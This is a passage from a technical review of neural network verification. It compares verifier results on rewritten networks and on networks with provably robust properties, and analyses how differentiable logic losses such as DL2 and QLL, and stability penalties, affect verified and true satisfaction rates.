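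They took 350 checks from four competition benchmarks, all of which verifiers had solved on the original networks within 60 or 120 seconds. They rewrote the always-on neurons in the first layer of the fully connected networks and every filter in the first layer of the convolutional ones. Verifiers had three times the original time limit on the rewritten and control networks. Marabou and nnenum, a verifier that tracks sets of possible values through the network, ran only on the fully connected networks. The figures below give verification time as a multiple of the time for the original network.

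| Benchmark | Verifier | Control, mean | Rewritten, mean | Rewritten, median | Rewritten, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, 156 checks | α,β-CROWN | 0.93 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.5 |
| | NeuralSAT | 1.13 | 1.85 | 1.19 | 6.7 |
| | nnenum | 1.10 | 1.41 | 1.15 | 4.9 |
| | Marabou | 1.25 | 2.84 | 1.42 | 56.6 |
| MNIST, fully connected, 41 checks | α,β-CROWN | 1.07 | 12.61 | 1.10 | 149.8 |
| | NeuralSAT | 1.11 | 6.39 | 1.29 | 66.2 |
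| | nnenum | 1.58 | 7.49 | 4.73 | 54.7 |
| | Marabou | 0.77 | 6.59 | 1.72 | 20.0 |
| Oval21, convolutional, 86 checks | α,β-CROWN | 1.12 | 2.99 | 1.87 | 26.2 |
| | NeuralSAT | 1.11 | 9.83 | 2.63 | 45.5 |
| SRI ResNet, convolutional, 67 checks | α,β-CROWN | 4.05 | 7.23 | 1.06 | 186.2 |
| | NeuralSAT | 1.07 | 4.94 | 1.88 | 79.4 |

The means are much higher than the medians because many of these checks were trivial. Their running time was mostly start-up, which extra unstable neurons do not affect. Checks that were harder to begin with usually slowed down more. Timeouts make the means too low, as in Xiao and colleagues' experiments.

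α,β-CROWN did not slow down at all on ACAS Xu. A likely reason is that these networks have only five inputs, so a verifier can split the input region instead of the neurons.

The control results are less clear for α,β-CROWN on SRI ResNet, where the control networks took four times as long as the originals on average. The verifier timed out on some controls even though it quickly solved both the original and the rewritten versions. A convolutional control can contain extra unstable neurons, because if a filter's output is unstable at some position, both of its copies are unstable there. This may explain part of the slowdown, but it cannot explain all of it, because NeuralSAT hardly slowed down on the same controls.

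Timeouts affect a verified rate more than slowdowns do. All four verifiers solved the 41 original MNIST checks. On the rewritten networks, NeuralSAT still solved all 41, while nnenum timed out on one, α,β-CROWN on three and Marabou on 13. Marabou's share of decided checks fell from 100% to 68%, although no network's function changed. Marabou had 360 seconds per check, twelve times as long as in Flinkow and colleagues' logic loss experiments.

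On the two convolutional benchmarks, Li and Nguyen reran 55 rewritten checks that had timed out for α,β-CROWN or NeuralSAT, with a limit of 20 minutes. Only seven finished. The original versions had all taken less than two minutes, so instability alone can stop a verifier from finishing a check in the time allowed.

These slowdowns cannot be used to estimate how much training affects verification time. Relusplitter deliberately adds instability in matched pairs, all in one layer. Two networks trained with different losses might differ by far fewer unstable neurons, or the difference might lie in later layers. Measuring how much easier one is to verify requires running the same verifier on both.

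### Relusplitter in the 2026 competition

Li and Nguyen also contributed a Relusplitter benchmark to VNN-COMP. Ladner and colleagues report the 2026 results for 120 checks, which combine original and rewritten networks:

| Tool | Verified | Violated | Not solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 96 | 24 | 0 |
| Vibecheck | 96 | 24 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 84 | 24 | 12 |
| ACT | 90 | 18 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 70 | 24 | 26 |
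| Bright | 58 | 24 | 38 |
| NNV | 51 | 6 | 63 |
| SuperSimple | 28 | 24 | 68 |
| n2v | 9 | 24 | 87 |

Seven of the nine tools, including SuperSimple, found every counterexample. Almost all the differences between the tools were in the proofs. SuperSimple proved 28 of the 96 true properties without branching, so most of the other 68 probably needed a search.

The two strongest tools solved everything in this benchmark and no longer time out on it. They may still be slower on the rewritten networks, but the scores would not show this, because the competition gave no points for speed and allowed three times as long for the rewritten networks as for the originals. The results also don't prove that α,β-CROWN has improved since Li and Nguyen's tests, which used different checks and hardware.

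It is also unclear how many of the other tools' failures come from the rewriting. The benchmark has 20 properties and 104 networks, which would fit one original and five rewritten versions for each property. If so, NeuralSAT's 12 missing proofs could all be for rewritten networks, or they could be for all six versions of two properties that were already too hard in their original form.

### Networks whose property is known to hold

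Rewriting preserves the answer to a check, but someone still has to find that answer. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, instead built networks for which a mathematical argument establishes robustness in advance. S is then 100%, and the verified rate equals p. Six of their nine constructions use ordinary fully connected or convolutional layers:

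- **Exclusive pairs.** Two neurons have inputs that always sum to the same positive number, so they can never both be off. The output depends on the larger of the two. The unstable two-neuron network in the first section has such a pair, with inputs x + 0.5 and 0.5 − x, which sum to 1. Interval bounds miss the connection and allow both neurons to be off at once.
- **Paired constants.** Two convolutional channels compute the same weighted sum s but add different constants, b and a smaller c. ReLU(s + b) − ReLU(s + c) is never negative, yet a verifier that relaxes the two ReLUs separately may get a negative lower bound.
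- **Corners.** The score of each wrong class is a convex function, so its largest value over a box is at a corner. Evaluating the corners gives the exact margin.
- **Exact radius.** A mixed-integer program finds the smallest change to the input that alters the predicted class, and the check uses a box just below that size.
- **Contraction.** Each convolutional layer shrinks any difference between two inputs by a fixed factor, so a deep network barely reacts to a small change.
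- **Constant region.** The first layers map the whole box to a single point, and the rest of the network can be as large as one likes.

Each verifier had 600 seconds per check on a server without a GPU, which probably handicapped the tools designed for one. These are the numbers of correct answers from four of the five verifiers tested:

| Construction | Checks | α,β-CROWN | PyRAT | NeuralSAT | Marabou |
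|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive pairs | 14 | 13 | 14 | 6 | 2 |
| Paired constants | 46 | 36 | 36 | 35 | 34 |
| Corners | 22 | 19 | 19 | 19 | 12 |
| Exact radius | 31 | 19 | 19 | 27 | 19 |
| Contraction | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Constant region | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

On the exclusive pairs, Marabou's verified rate was 14% and PyRAT's was 100%, even though the networks were the same and the property held every time. A low verified rate can therefore come entirely from the choice of verifier.

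The constant-region networks are the opposite of Relusplitter's. Their first-layer neurons are off throughout the box, so every later neuron receives fixed inputs, and interval arithmetic alone shows that every neuron is stable. All four verifiers finished in about four to six seconds on average. There were only five such checks, but their results fit the earlier evidence that the number of neurons matters much less than the number of unstable ones.

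Troxell and colleagues also measured five features of each check that might make it hard:

- the smallest margin at a sample of points in the region
- how far the interval bound falls below that margin, relative to its size
- the share of neurons that are unstable
- the number of clearly different gradients at the sampled points, which indicates how many linear pieces the function has
- the number of inputs to which the margin is sensitive

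The share of unstable neurons had little effect on timeouts when the margin was sensitive to only a few inputs. In the corner networks, sampling found only one kind of local behaviour, but verifiers still slowed down or timed out as the interval bounds became looser. This agrees with Tsay's results for the looseness penalty. Comparisons of training methods should therefore report both how loose the bounds are and how many neurons are unstable.

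### Wrong answers and hidden counterexamples

Tests with known answers also expose errors in verifiers. When Troxell and colleagues set the box to 99.9% of the exact radius, several verifiers reported counterexamples that do not exist, mostly because of rounding. Some of the missing answers in the exact-radius row may therefore be errors rather than timeouts. In separate tests on non-robust networks, they found a verifier that could report a proof when a counterexample existed. The bug affected properties that can be violated in several ways, and the developers have since fixed it.

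SoundnessBench, another benchmark in the 2026 competition, tests for false proofs by including counterexamples that ordinary attacks are unlikely to find. According to Ladner and colleagues, SuperSimple's attack found no counterexamples in 60 checks, while α,β-CROWN found them in 45. Based on SuperSimple's attack alone, the satisfaction rate could have been as high as 100%, but it was at most 25%. NeuralSAT received eight penalties on this benchmark, and α,β-CROWN received one.

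These counterexamples were designed to be hard to find, so the gap will usually be smaller in practice. But logic losses train a network against an attack, and the same kind of attack may then miss the counterexamples that remain. This may be why Marabou found many counterexamples for Flinkow and colleagues' DL2 classifier, although their attack had found hardly any.

### Finding stable neurons during the search

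VeriStable, the verifier from *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024), leaves the network unchanged and looks for neurons that become stable within a branch. In the rewritten network at the start of this section, all four neurons are initially unstable. Once the verifier assumes that x is at least 0, it can deduce that the other three neurons are stable too. A verifier that misses this may split neurons that can no longer switch.

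VeriStable's method is now part of NeuralSAT. Li and Nguyen cite the 2024 paper as part of that tool's foundations, as does the competition report. NeuralSAT combines bounds with a technique from logic solvers. When a combination of neuron states leads to a contradiction, it records the combination and avoids it in the rest of the search.

NeuralSAT looks for stable neurons during its search, which should help on rewritten networks, and it was the only one of the four verifiers to solve all 41 rewritten MNIST checks. But on Oval21 it timed out on many rewritten networks that α,β-CROWN verified, and it proved only six of the 14 exclusive-pair networks. These experiments compare whole verifiers, so they cannot isolate the benefit of finding stable neurons during the search. Isolating it would require running NeuralSAT with and without this feature, on networks before and after rewriting.

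## What verifiers report on networks trained with logic losses

Training with a logic loss can change both how often a property holds and how hard it is to prove. The number of undecided checks limits how much of an increase in the verified rate can come from easier proofs. For several properties, this limit is low enough to show that most of the increase comes from the property holding more often.

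### What undecided checks can hide

In V = S × p, the verified rate V falls short of the true satisfaction rate S by the share of checks on which the property holds but the verifier runs out of time. Call this share T, so that V = S − T. It cannot be larger than the undecided share U. When one network has a higher verified rate than another, the lead splits into two parts:

$$V_2 - V_1 = (S_2 - S_1) + (T_1 - T_2).$$

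The first bracket is the difference in how often the property holds. The second is the difference due to easier verification, and it is at most U₁, the share of cases left undecided for the network with the lower verified rate. Suppose one network has a verified rate of 30% with 20% undecided, and another has a verified rate of 80%. Easier verification can account for at most 20 of the 50 points, so the rates at which the property actually holds differ by at least 30 points.

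### Small networks and a 30-second limit

The most detailed results come from Flinkow and colleagues, who introduced a new logic loss, Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL), in 2026. They trained small convolutional networks with two convolutional layers, of four and eight channels, and one hidden fully connected layer. They kept the number of ReLUs low so that Marabou could verify the networks, and limited each check to 30 seconds. They trained every network with five random seeds and report the averages.

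Marabou checked a fixed random sample of the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST test images, and the reported percentages are consistent with a sample of 100. The attacks ran on the whole test set, so an upper limit taken from an attack could be off by about five percentage points when applied to the sample.

The baseline networks were trained with neither a logic loss nor adversarial training, so comparing them with the logic-trained networks can't separate the effects of the two. Comparing two logics better isolates the effect of the choice of logic, because all the logic-trained networks were trained on adversarial inputs, with the logic term's influence kept at the same level relative to the prediction loss.

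All the networks also used the same weight decay coefficient, 0.0001, and a learning rate of 0.001. In PyTorch, which these experiments used, those settings shrink each weight by one part in ten million per training step, or about 0.1% over the roughly 11,800 steps of an MNIST run. Weight decay therefore can't have made any of these networks noticeably easier to verify, although the logic losses may themselves have changed the size of the weights.

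### How QLL differs from DL2

DL2 gives a satisfied comparison a loss of exactly zero, and it guarantees that the loss is zero exactly when the property holds. Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* that this guarantee is of little use because in practice the loss never reaches zero. The guarantee also doesn't explain why a lower loss should make the property hold more often. At single inputs the DL2 loss often does reach zero, which causes another problem because the gradient vanishes there.

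QLL lets the loss go below zero:

- The comparison a ≤ b costs a − b, which is negative when it holds and keeps falling as the gap widens.
- "And" combines two costs a and b into (1/p) log(e^{pa} + e^{pb}), a smooth version of the larger cost.
- "Or" combines them into −(1/p) log(e^{−pa} + e^{−pb}), a smooth version of the smaller cost.

In these formulas, p is a hardness setting, unrelated to the share p in V = S × p. As it grows, "and" approaches the exact maximum and "or" approaches the exact minimum.

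Suppose the network gives a picture of a shirt a score of 3 for "shirt", 2 for "sneaker" and 1 for "sandal", and the property requires that neither kind of footwear outscore the shirt. QLL assigns the two comparisons losses of −1 and −2. With a hardness of 1, the combined loss is −0.69, and 73% of the gradient goes to the sneaker comparison and 27% to the sandal one. With a hardness of 5, more than 99% goes to the sneaker comparison. The two shares always add up to 100%, so training with QLL keeps pushing the shirt's lead wider, however large it already is. For the same scores, DL2 gives a loss of 0 and no gradient.

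The missing gradient also weakens the attack during training, because the attack tries to increase the same loss. If it starts at a point where the property holds, the DL2 loss is flat around that point and the attack has no direction to follow. Flinkow and colleagues measured this effect by attacking their DL2 clothing and footwear networks with two different losses. The attack using DL2's loss failed on 99.8% of images, while the one using QLL's loss failed on only 61.8%. DL2 training had evidently missed counterexamples on more than a third of the images.

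QLL may therefore help in two ways. Its attack finds counterexamples that DL2's attack misses, which should make the property hold more often. Its loss also rewards wider margins, which should make proofs easier.

### Clothing and footwear

The table gives results for the clothing and footwear property at the training radius, ε = 0.1. STL is a loss based on Signal Temporal Logic. It also goes below zero but combines comparisons differently. Its setting ν plays the same role as QLL's hardness.

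| Training | Clean accuracy | QLL attack fails | Verified | Undecided | Range for the true satisfaction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 87.4% | 35.8% | 19.0% | 1.8% | 19.0–20.8% |
| DL2 | 86.9% | 61.8% | 31.0% | 36.6% | 31.0–67.6% |
| STL, ν = 1 | 87.0% | 58.3% | 28.4% | 34.4% | 28.4–62.8% |
| QLL, hardness 1 | 84.4% | 99.4% | 97.4% | 2.0% | 97.4–99.4% |
| QLL, hardness 5 | 85.2% | 99.0% | 87.2% | 12.0% | 87.2–99.2% |

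With a hardness of 1, QLL leads DL2 by 66.4 points. Even if the property held in every check that Marabou left undecided for DL2, timeouts would explain only 36.6 of those points. The true rates therefore differ by at least 29.8 points, or about 36 if the QLL attack's limit of 61.8% also applies to the sample. For the RS loss on CIFAR-10, by contrast, the two ranges overlapped, so the whole gain could have come from faster proofs.

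Some of QLL's remaining lead probably comes from easier verification. Marabou proved at least 98% of the true cases for QLL, but possibly less than half for DL2.

All five baseline runs gave exactly 19.0%, which may come entirely from images for which the property holds automatically. The property counts t-shirts, pullovers, dresses, coats and shirts as clothing, and sandals, sneakers and ankle boots as footwear. Trousers and bags, which make up a fifth of the test set, belong to neither group, so the formula puts no condition on them. If the sample contained 19 of them, they were the only images for which Marabou proved the property on the baseline.

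On that reading, only 81 images gave a real check. The true rate on those is between 0% and 2% for the baseline, between 15% and 60% for DL2, and between 97% and 99% for QLL with a hardness of 1. The baseline's high share of proofs finished in time then doesn't show how hard its networks are to verify, because the proofs it got were empty.

The ranges for DL2 and the baseline do not overlap, so DL2 made the property hold more often, but it also left far more checks undecided. Most of the baseline's checks ended in a counterexample. DL2 removed many of the counterexamples that Marabou finds easily, which left cases that Marabou could neither prove nor refute in 30 seconds.

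The DL2 runs varied widely, though, with a standard deviation of 19 points. If the empty cases guarantee a rate of at least 19%, one run must account for at least three fifths of the total gain. Checks of the same networks at half the radius give better evidence, and the DL2 runs varied much less there. The true rate at that radius was between 54.0% and 66.4% for the baseline and between 85.6% and 94.4% for DL2, a rise of at least 19 points.

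Within QLL, a hardness of 1 gave a verified rate 10 points higher than a hardness of 5, but the 12.0% of checks that were undecided could account for the whole difference. The attack failed on about 99% of images in both cases, so the property probably holds almost equally often, and the difference may lie in how easy the networks are to verify. The difference may also be due to chance, because the standard deviation was 12 points with a hardness of 5.

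### QLL's lead across seven cases

Flinkow and colleagues tested four other properties. The first requires the correct class's score to stay above a fixed threshold. The second is ordinary robustness, which requires the predicted class to stay correct. The last two concern 68 test photographs of a die, on which the network must name the three visible faces. One requires the network never to name two opposite faces, and the other requires it to name exactly one face from each opposite pair.

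The last column below is QLL's verified rate minus the upper end of DL2's range, which is the part of QLL's lead that cannot be due to timeouts.

| Property | DL2: range for the true rate | QLL: verified | QLL's lead in verified rate | Part that timeouts cannot explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing and footwear | 31.0–67.6% | 97.4% | 66.4 points | 29.8 points |
| Score above threshold, MNIST | 24.2–53.4% | 93.4% | 69.2 | 40.0 |
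| Score above threshold, Fashion-MNIST | 15.2–33.0% | 99.0% | 83.8 | 66.0 |
| Robustness, MNIST | 10.4–36.8% | 46.0% | 35.6 | 9.2 |
| Robustness, Fashion-MNIST | 0–12.0% | 23.2% | 23.2 | 11.2 |
| No opposite faces | 13.5–17.9% | 82.9% | 69.4 | 65.0 |
| Exactly one of each pair | 3.2–9.7% | 14.7% | 11.5 | 5.0 |

The last column is positive in every row, so QLL networks satisfied every property more often on average than DL2 networks did. The clothing row uses a hardness of 1 and the "no opposite faces" row uses a hardness of 2, the best settings for those properties. With a hardness of 5, the last column would still show 19.6 and 51.8 points for those rows, respectively.

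Even less of QLL's gain over the baseline can come from easier verification. At most 6% of the baseline's checks were undecided, except for the MNIST threshold, where 14.2% were. On both robustness properties, Marabou found a counterexample for the baseline network on every image, so the whole gain there came from images where the property failed for the baseline and holds for the QLL network.

DL2 has a smaller advantage over the baseline. Its verified rate is above the baseline's range for clothing and footwear, for both thresholds and for robustness on MNIST. For robustness on Fashion-MNIST and for the two dice properties, the ranges overlap, so DL2 may not have helped.

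### Robustness and the spread between runs

DL2's average result for MNIST robustness at ε = 0.2 is misleading. Its mean verified rate over five runs was 10.4%, with a standard deviation of 21.6 points. Five percentages can have that mean and spread only if one of them is between about 46% and 49% and the other four average about 1%. One DL2 run therefore did about as well as the average QLL run, and almost nothing was verified in the other four.

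The QLL runs also varied a lot, with a mean of 46.0% and a standard deviation of 23.2 points. The 9.2 points that timeouts cannot explain are small compared with these spreads, so five runs per method are too few to rule out chance. The results of the QLL attack support a real difference, since it failed on 67.8% of test images for QLL and 23.1% for DL2.

The comparison is clearer at half the radius. QLL's verified rate there was 88.2%, with a standard deviation of only 2.7 points and 0.8% undecided. DL2's true rate was between 38.6% and 50.8%, so QLL was ahead by at least 37 points. QLL's undecided share rises to 30.0% at the full radius, so its networks are evidently not easy to verify in every region.

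Flinkow and colleagues trained networks with four fuzzy logics, which represent truth as a number between 0 and 1. For each logic, Marabou verified this property for no images and left at most 0.5% undecided, so the property held for at most 0.5% of images. Attacks using the fuzzy losses failed to find a violation on 92% to 95% of images. The QLL attack failed to find one on only 0.3% or fewer, in close agreement with Marabou.

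STL did little better, with no verified cases and 4.0% undecided. A longer time limit could hardly change the ranking, because STL and the fuzzy logics would remain far below QLL's verified rate even if all their undecided cases were verified.

### The effect of stopping at zero

The threshold property is the simplest test of why QLL does better than DL2. It contains a single comparison, with no "and" or "or", so QLL and STL reduce to the same loss and gave identical results. DL2's loss differs only in stopping at zero once the score reaches the threshold, so this accounts for the whole difference in results between DL2 and the other two. On Fashion-MNIST, that difference was at least 66 points in the true satisfaction rate.

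Flinkow and colleagues suggest that the vanishing gradient is part of the cause, along with a range of values that better matches the prediction loss. Training can also satisfy this property easily by raising every class's score equally, because the scores are raw outputs and the prediction loss depends only on the differences between them. For example, adding 10 to every class's constant in the last layer leaves the predictions unchanged but raises the correct class's score, and so its margin above the threshold, by 10 everywhere. This changes neither the hidden neurons nor the relaxation error.

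QLL and STL keep rewarding such a shift, while DL2 stops rewarding it once the attack can no longer push the score below the threshold. Nobody has checked whether the trained networks made this shift. If they did, the property would hold and the proofs would be easy, but the networks would be no more robust in the usual sense, because a score can stay above its threshold while another class overtakes it. Flinkow and colleagues point out that the property does not prevent the predicted class from changing.

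The dice results are less open to this objection. A network could satisfy the "no opposite faces" property by lowering all its scores until it predicts no faces, but its accuracy would collapse. Accuracy with QLL was between 82.9% and 84.4%, compared with 83.8% for the baseline. The verifier left few checks undecided with any method, so the verified rate is close to the true rate.

QLL and STL reached about 70% to 83% on that property, while the baseline, DL2 and the fuzzy logics stayed between 12% and 14%. Two of the fuzzy logics, Gödel and Łukasiewicz, matched the baseline exactly in accuracy and in verified and undecided shares at both radii, so their losses probably never changed the networks.

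STL's results also don't support Flinkow and colleagues' claim that QLL reaches substantially higher verified rates than every competing logic on every constraint. STL ties with QLL on both thresholds, and its best setting reaches 82.4% on the "no opposite faces" property, against QLL's 82.9%. On the "exactly one" property, QLL leads STL by about four points, with standard deviations of around ten.

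### Margins, stability and longer limits

Wider margins are a plausible reason why QLL's checks finish more often. But a network could also lower its QLL loss by scaling up its last layer, which widens the margin without making proofs easier. Fewer unstable neurons could also explain the quick proofs. QLL's clothing networks with a hardness of 1 were 3.0 points less accurate than the baseline. That drop would fit a simpler function whose neurons switch on and off less often, but it would also fit a network that lost some accuracy in order to satisfy a demanding property.

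Flinkow and colleagues report neither margins nor counts of unstable neurons, so their results do not distinguish between these explanations. Both quantities could be measured on the trained networks. If QLL's networks had about as many unstable neurons as DL2's but much wider margins relative to the relaxation error, the margin would be the more likely cause.

STL's results are hard to explain by the gradient below zero alone. STL also keeps rewarding comparisons that are already satisfied, yet on clothing and footwear its verified and undecided shares were about the same as DL2's. Flinkow and colleagues point out that the gradient of STL's "and" often differs strongly from that of an exact maximum, whereas QLL's stays close to it. When a property contains several comparisons, the way a logic combines them may therefore matter as much as its gradient below zero.

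A longer time limit or a faster verifier could narrow the ranges by settling more of the undecided checks, especially DL2's clothing checks. The code and data for the logic experiments are public, so other researchers could retrain the networks and rerun the undecided checks.

### Two earlier sets of verifier results

Some members of the same group had already used Marabou on logic-trained networks. Their conference poster, *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning with Logical Constraints* (Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan, 2025), reports results for the threshold property on 500 MNIST images, again with a limit of 30 seconds. They trained the networks for ε = 0.4 and also checked them at two smaller radii.

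The poster gives each result as a fraction, such as 384 out of 413. Most of the denominators are below 500, presumably because the missing checks timed out. Under that assumption, the ranges are:

| ε | Training | Rate as reported | Verified, of all 500 | Undecided | Range for the true satisfaction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Baseline | 0.68% | 0.6% | 11.2% | 0.6–11.8% |
| | DL2 | 92.98% | 76.8% | 17.4% | 76.8–94.2% |
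| | Fuzzy logic | 92.70% | 73.6% | 20.6% | 73.6–94.2% |
| 0.3 | Baseline | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | DL2 | 55.29% | 36.6% | 33.8% | 36.6–70.4% |
| | Fuzzy logic | 52.16% | 31.4% | 39.8% | 31.4–71.2% |
| 0.4 | Baseline | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | DL2 | 20.51% | 14.6% | 28.8% | 14.6–43.4% |
| | Fuzzy logic | 9.22% | 5.4% | 41.4% | 5.4–46.8% |

Both logics clearly made the property hold more often than in the baseline. At ε = 0.2, for instance, the true rate rose by at least 65 points with DL2 and 62 with the fuzzy logic.

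The results are not enough to rank the two logics. At ε = 0.4, their ranges overlap almost completely, even though the reported rate for DL2 is more than twice as high. Leaving undecided checks out of the denominator is accurate only if the property holds as often in those checks as in the decided ones, which is not guaranteed.

It would not be surprising if the two had similar true rates. *Comparing differentiable logics for learning with logical constraints* (Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan, 2024), the journal article behind the poster, defines a fuzzy comparison that measures the violation relative to the size of the two numbers, so 21 ≤ 20 is as bad as 21,000 ≤ 20,000. DL2 measures the absolute violation. On a property with a single comparison, the two losses therefore differ only in scale, and both stop changing once the property holds.

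An attack failed on every test image for both logics, but Marabou found counterexamples for more than half of the sample at ε = 0.4. Studies that report only attacks can therefore overstate how often a network satisfies a property. In *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025), Flinkow and colleagues trained a controller for a gliding drone to pitch down when it is far above its planned path. The attack failed on 98.44% of test inputs with DL2 and on 34.38% without a logic loss. They did not run a verifier, so the property could hold for far fewer than 98% of the inputs with DL2. They write that loss-based methods give almost no formal guarantees.

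The other 2025 experiment, from the poster *Property-driven Machine Learning with Differentiable Logics*, tests the "no opposite faces" property on 69 photographs of dice, with a radius of 16/255. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2025) compare DL2 and two fuzzy logics with their own smooth logic. This logic replaces DL2's max(a − b, 0) with a smooth curve that approaches zero but never reaches it, so some gradient remains after a comparison holds.

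Marabou proved the property for 66 of the 69 images after training with the smooth logic and for none after training with any other method. If the missing checks are again timeouts, Marabou left 20 images undecided for DL2, four for each fuzzy logic and three for the baseline. The property then held for at least 95.7% of the images with the smooth logic and at most 29.0% with DL2, so at least two thirds of the images satisfied it with the smooth logic but not with DL2.

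In the 2026 experiments, QLL reached only 82.9% on this property at a quarter of the radius, and its networks were less accurate. The two setups must therefore differ in more than the loss, so the results do not show which of the two smooth logics is better.

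## What happens when a stability or sparsity penalty is added to a logic loss

No published experiment appears to have trained networks using a differentiable logic such as DL2 or QLL both with and without a stability or sparsity penalty. Two studies of control systems come close. Both train a network to satisfy a specified condition, add a term meant to make that condition easier to prove, and then try to prove it.

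### Two studies from control

*SEEV* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) trains control barrier functions, which give every state of a system a number b. The states with b ≥ 0 form a region that the system must never leave. This region must contain no unsafe state, and at every point on its edge, where b = 0, some permitted control input must keep the system inside. If b is a ReLU network, the edge consists of flat pieces, one for each on/off pattern that occurs there, and the verifier has to check them all.

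One part of the training loss is max(ε − b, 0) at safe states and max(ε + b, 0) at unsafe ones, which are the losses DL2 assigns to the comparisons ε ≤ b and b ≤ −ε. Another part penalises states where no permitted input satisfies the edge condition. The last part is related to the stability penalties. It replaces each neuron's on/off state with a smooth function of its pre-activation and penalises differences between the smoothed patterns at points near the edge.

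Zhang and colleagues tried this penalty at three strengths. The table gives the number of pieces on the edge:

| Task and network | No penalty | Strength 1 | Strength 10 | Strength 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding an obstacle, 4 layers of 16 | 156 | 170 | 147 | 64 |
| Spacecraft docking, 2 layers of 8 | 2,868 | 2,753 | 1,559 | 418 |
| Spacecraft docking, 4 layers of 8 | 6,371 | 6,218 | 3,055 | 627 |
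| Spacecraft docking, 2 layers of 16 | verifier timed out | 204,175 | 68,783 | 13,930 |

At strength 50, the penalty removed about nine tenths of the pieces from the deeper spacecraft network, and the region still covered the same share of the safe states. On the obstacle task, coverage changed by about 6% at most, in either direction. A weak penalty had almost no effect. A penalty on neuron patterns can therefore be added to a DL2-style loss without greatly changing coverage, at least on networks with a few dozen neurons. The comparison uses only piece counts and coverage, so it doesn't show whether the penalty also changed how often training produced a valid function.

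Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, combine a logical condition with an L1 penalty. They train a controller together with a function V. If V falls at every step, this proves that the system settles at its target. For every state in a box, either V must be at least some limit ρ, or V must fall by a set fraction and the next state must stay in the box. The loss for this condition adds the terms joined by "and", as DL2 does, but takes the smaller of the terms joined by "or", where DL2 multiplies them. It is zero once the condition holds. They use an attack to find counterexamples.

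Yang and colleagues added the L1 term explicitly to ease verification. α,β-CROWN then proved the condition in 33 seconds for a pendulum and in 8.9 hours for a simulated quadrotor with a distance sensor. Their main experiments compare whole methods, so they do not isolate the effect of the L1 term. The wording of the condition clearly mattered. When they required V to fall everywhere in the box, without the "or" clause, the attack kept finding counterexamples for the quadrotor, so the condition could not be proved.

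### A penalty on top of adversarial training

For image classifiers, the closest evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who added their consistency penalty to standard adversarial training. Adversarial training resembles a logic loss for robustness, since both train on a bad point that an attack finds. These are their results for three MNIST networks at ε = 0.2:

| Network | Consistency penalty | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Stable neurons | Verified rate |
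|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 million weights | no | 98.2% | 91.8% | 65.7% | 86.7% |
| | yes | 94.3% | 81.9% | 93.8% | 76.7% |
| 0.17 million weights | no | 98.3% | 88.8% | 66.1% | 71.3% |
| | yes | 92.6% | 76.0% | 92.3% | 59.5% |
| 1.9 million weights | no | 99.3% | 95.5% | 10.0% | 0.2% |
| | yes | 98.9% | 95.9% | 80.6% | 83.4% |

On the two small networks, the penalty stabilised most of the remaining unstable neurons, but the verified rate fell by 10 to 12 points and accuracy under attack fell by about as much. On the smallest network, the gap between accuracy under attack and the verified rate was 5 points both with and without the penalty. Easier proofs could therefore add little, and the penalty only made the network less robust. On the largest network, the gap was 95 points without the penalty, which closed most of it. Each row is a single training run, but the contrast between the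 small and large networks is large.

A stability penalty should likewise raise a logic-trained network's verified rate only if many true cases are still undecided. Only 2.0% of cases are undecided for QLL's clothing networks, so the penalty could barely raise their verified rate.

The next four subsections reason from the loss formulas, and name an experiment wherever one bears on the point.

### When the logic loss stops pushing

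Write the full training loss as

$$L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda L_{\text{logic}} + \mu R,$$

where R is the penalty and μ its coefficient. Once the property holds at the attacked point, DL2's loss and gradient are both zero, and the logic term no longer resists anything the penalty does.

Suppose a model with one weight, y = wx, takes inputs x between 0.9 and 1.1 and must satisfy y ≥ 0.7. The worst point is x = 0.9, so the property holds if w is at least 0.778. This example uses λ = 1 and an L1 penalty with μ = 0.1, and it leaves out the prediction loss. The table shows the net push on w, where a positive value means that training raises w.

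| w | Margin | DL2 and L1 | QLL and L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.07 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| 1.5 | 0.65 | −0.1 | +0.8 |

With DL2, the weight drifts down to 0.778 and stays there, with a margin of zero, whereas with QLL the weight keeps growing until the prediction loss stops it. An L1 penalty could therefore lose part of its benefit under DL2, because it narrows the bounds but also removes the margin. A margin near zero also makes it more likely that the attack misses counterexamples.

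In a real classifier, the prediction loss helps preserve a property about which score is highest, because minimizing it raises the correct class's score relative to the others. It does not help preserve a threshold on a single score, because it depends only on differences between scores.

DL2's loss is zero for a batch only if its attack finds no violation on any training image in that batch. Flinkow and colleagues used batches of 512, and DL2's own attack succeeded on about 0.2% of test images for the clothing property. If training images behave the same way, a batch contains about one violation on average, and roughly a third of batches contain none. In those batches, the logic loss does not counteract the penalty.

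### Thresholds, rankings and smaller weights

Flinkow and colleagues set their MNIST threshold at 0.7. Suppose that at the worst point in the box, the correct class scores 2 and two other classes score 1.2 and 0.5. Multiplying the last layer's weights and constants by 0.3 changes these scores to 0.6, 0.36 and 0.15. The correct class remains highest, so the ranking property still holds, but 0.6 is below 0.7, so the threshold property fails.

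An actual L1 penalty does not scale all the weights by one factor. It takes about the same amount off each of them, and this can change a ranking. Let four hidden neurons all output 1. Class A has a weight of 0.3 on each of them, and class B has a weight of 1 on one neuron and 0 on the rest:

| Last-layer weights | Score of A | Score of B | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.2 | 1.0 | A |
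| All halved | 0.6 | 0.5 | A |
| 0.1 taken off each nonzero weight | 0.8 | 0.9 | B |

An L2 penalty shrinks each weight in proportion to its size, so on the last layer it is closer to the harmless case.

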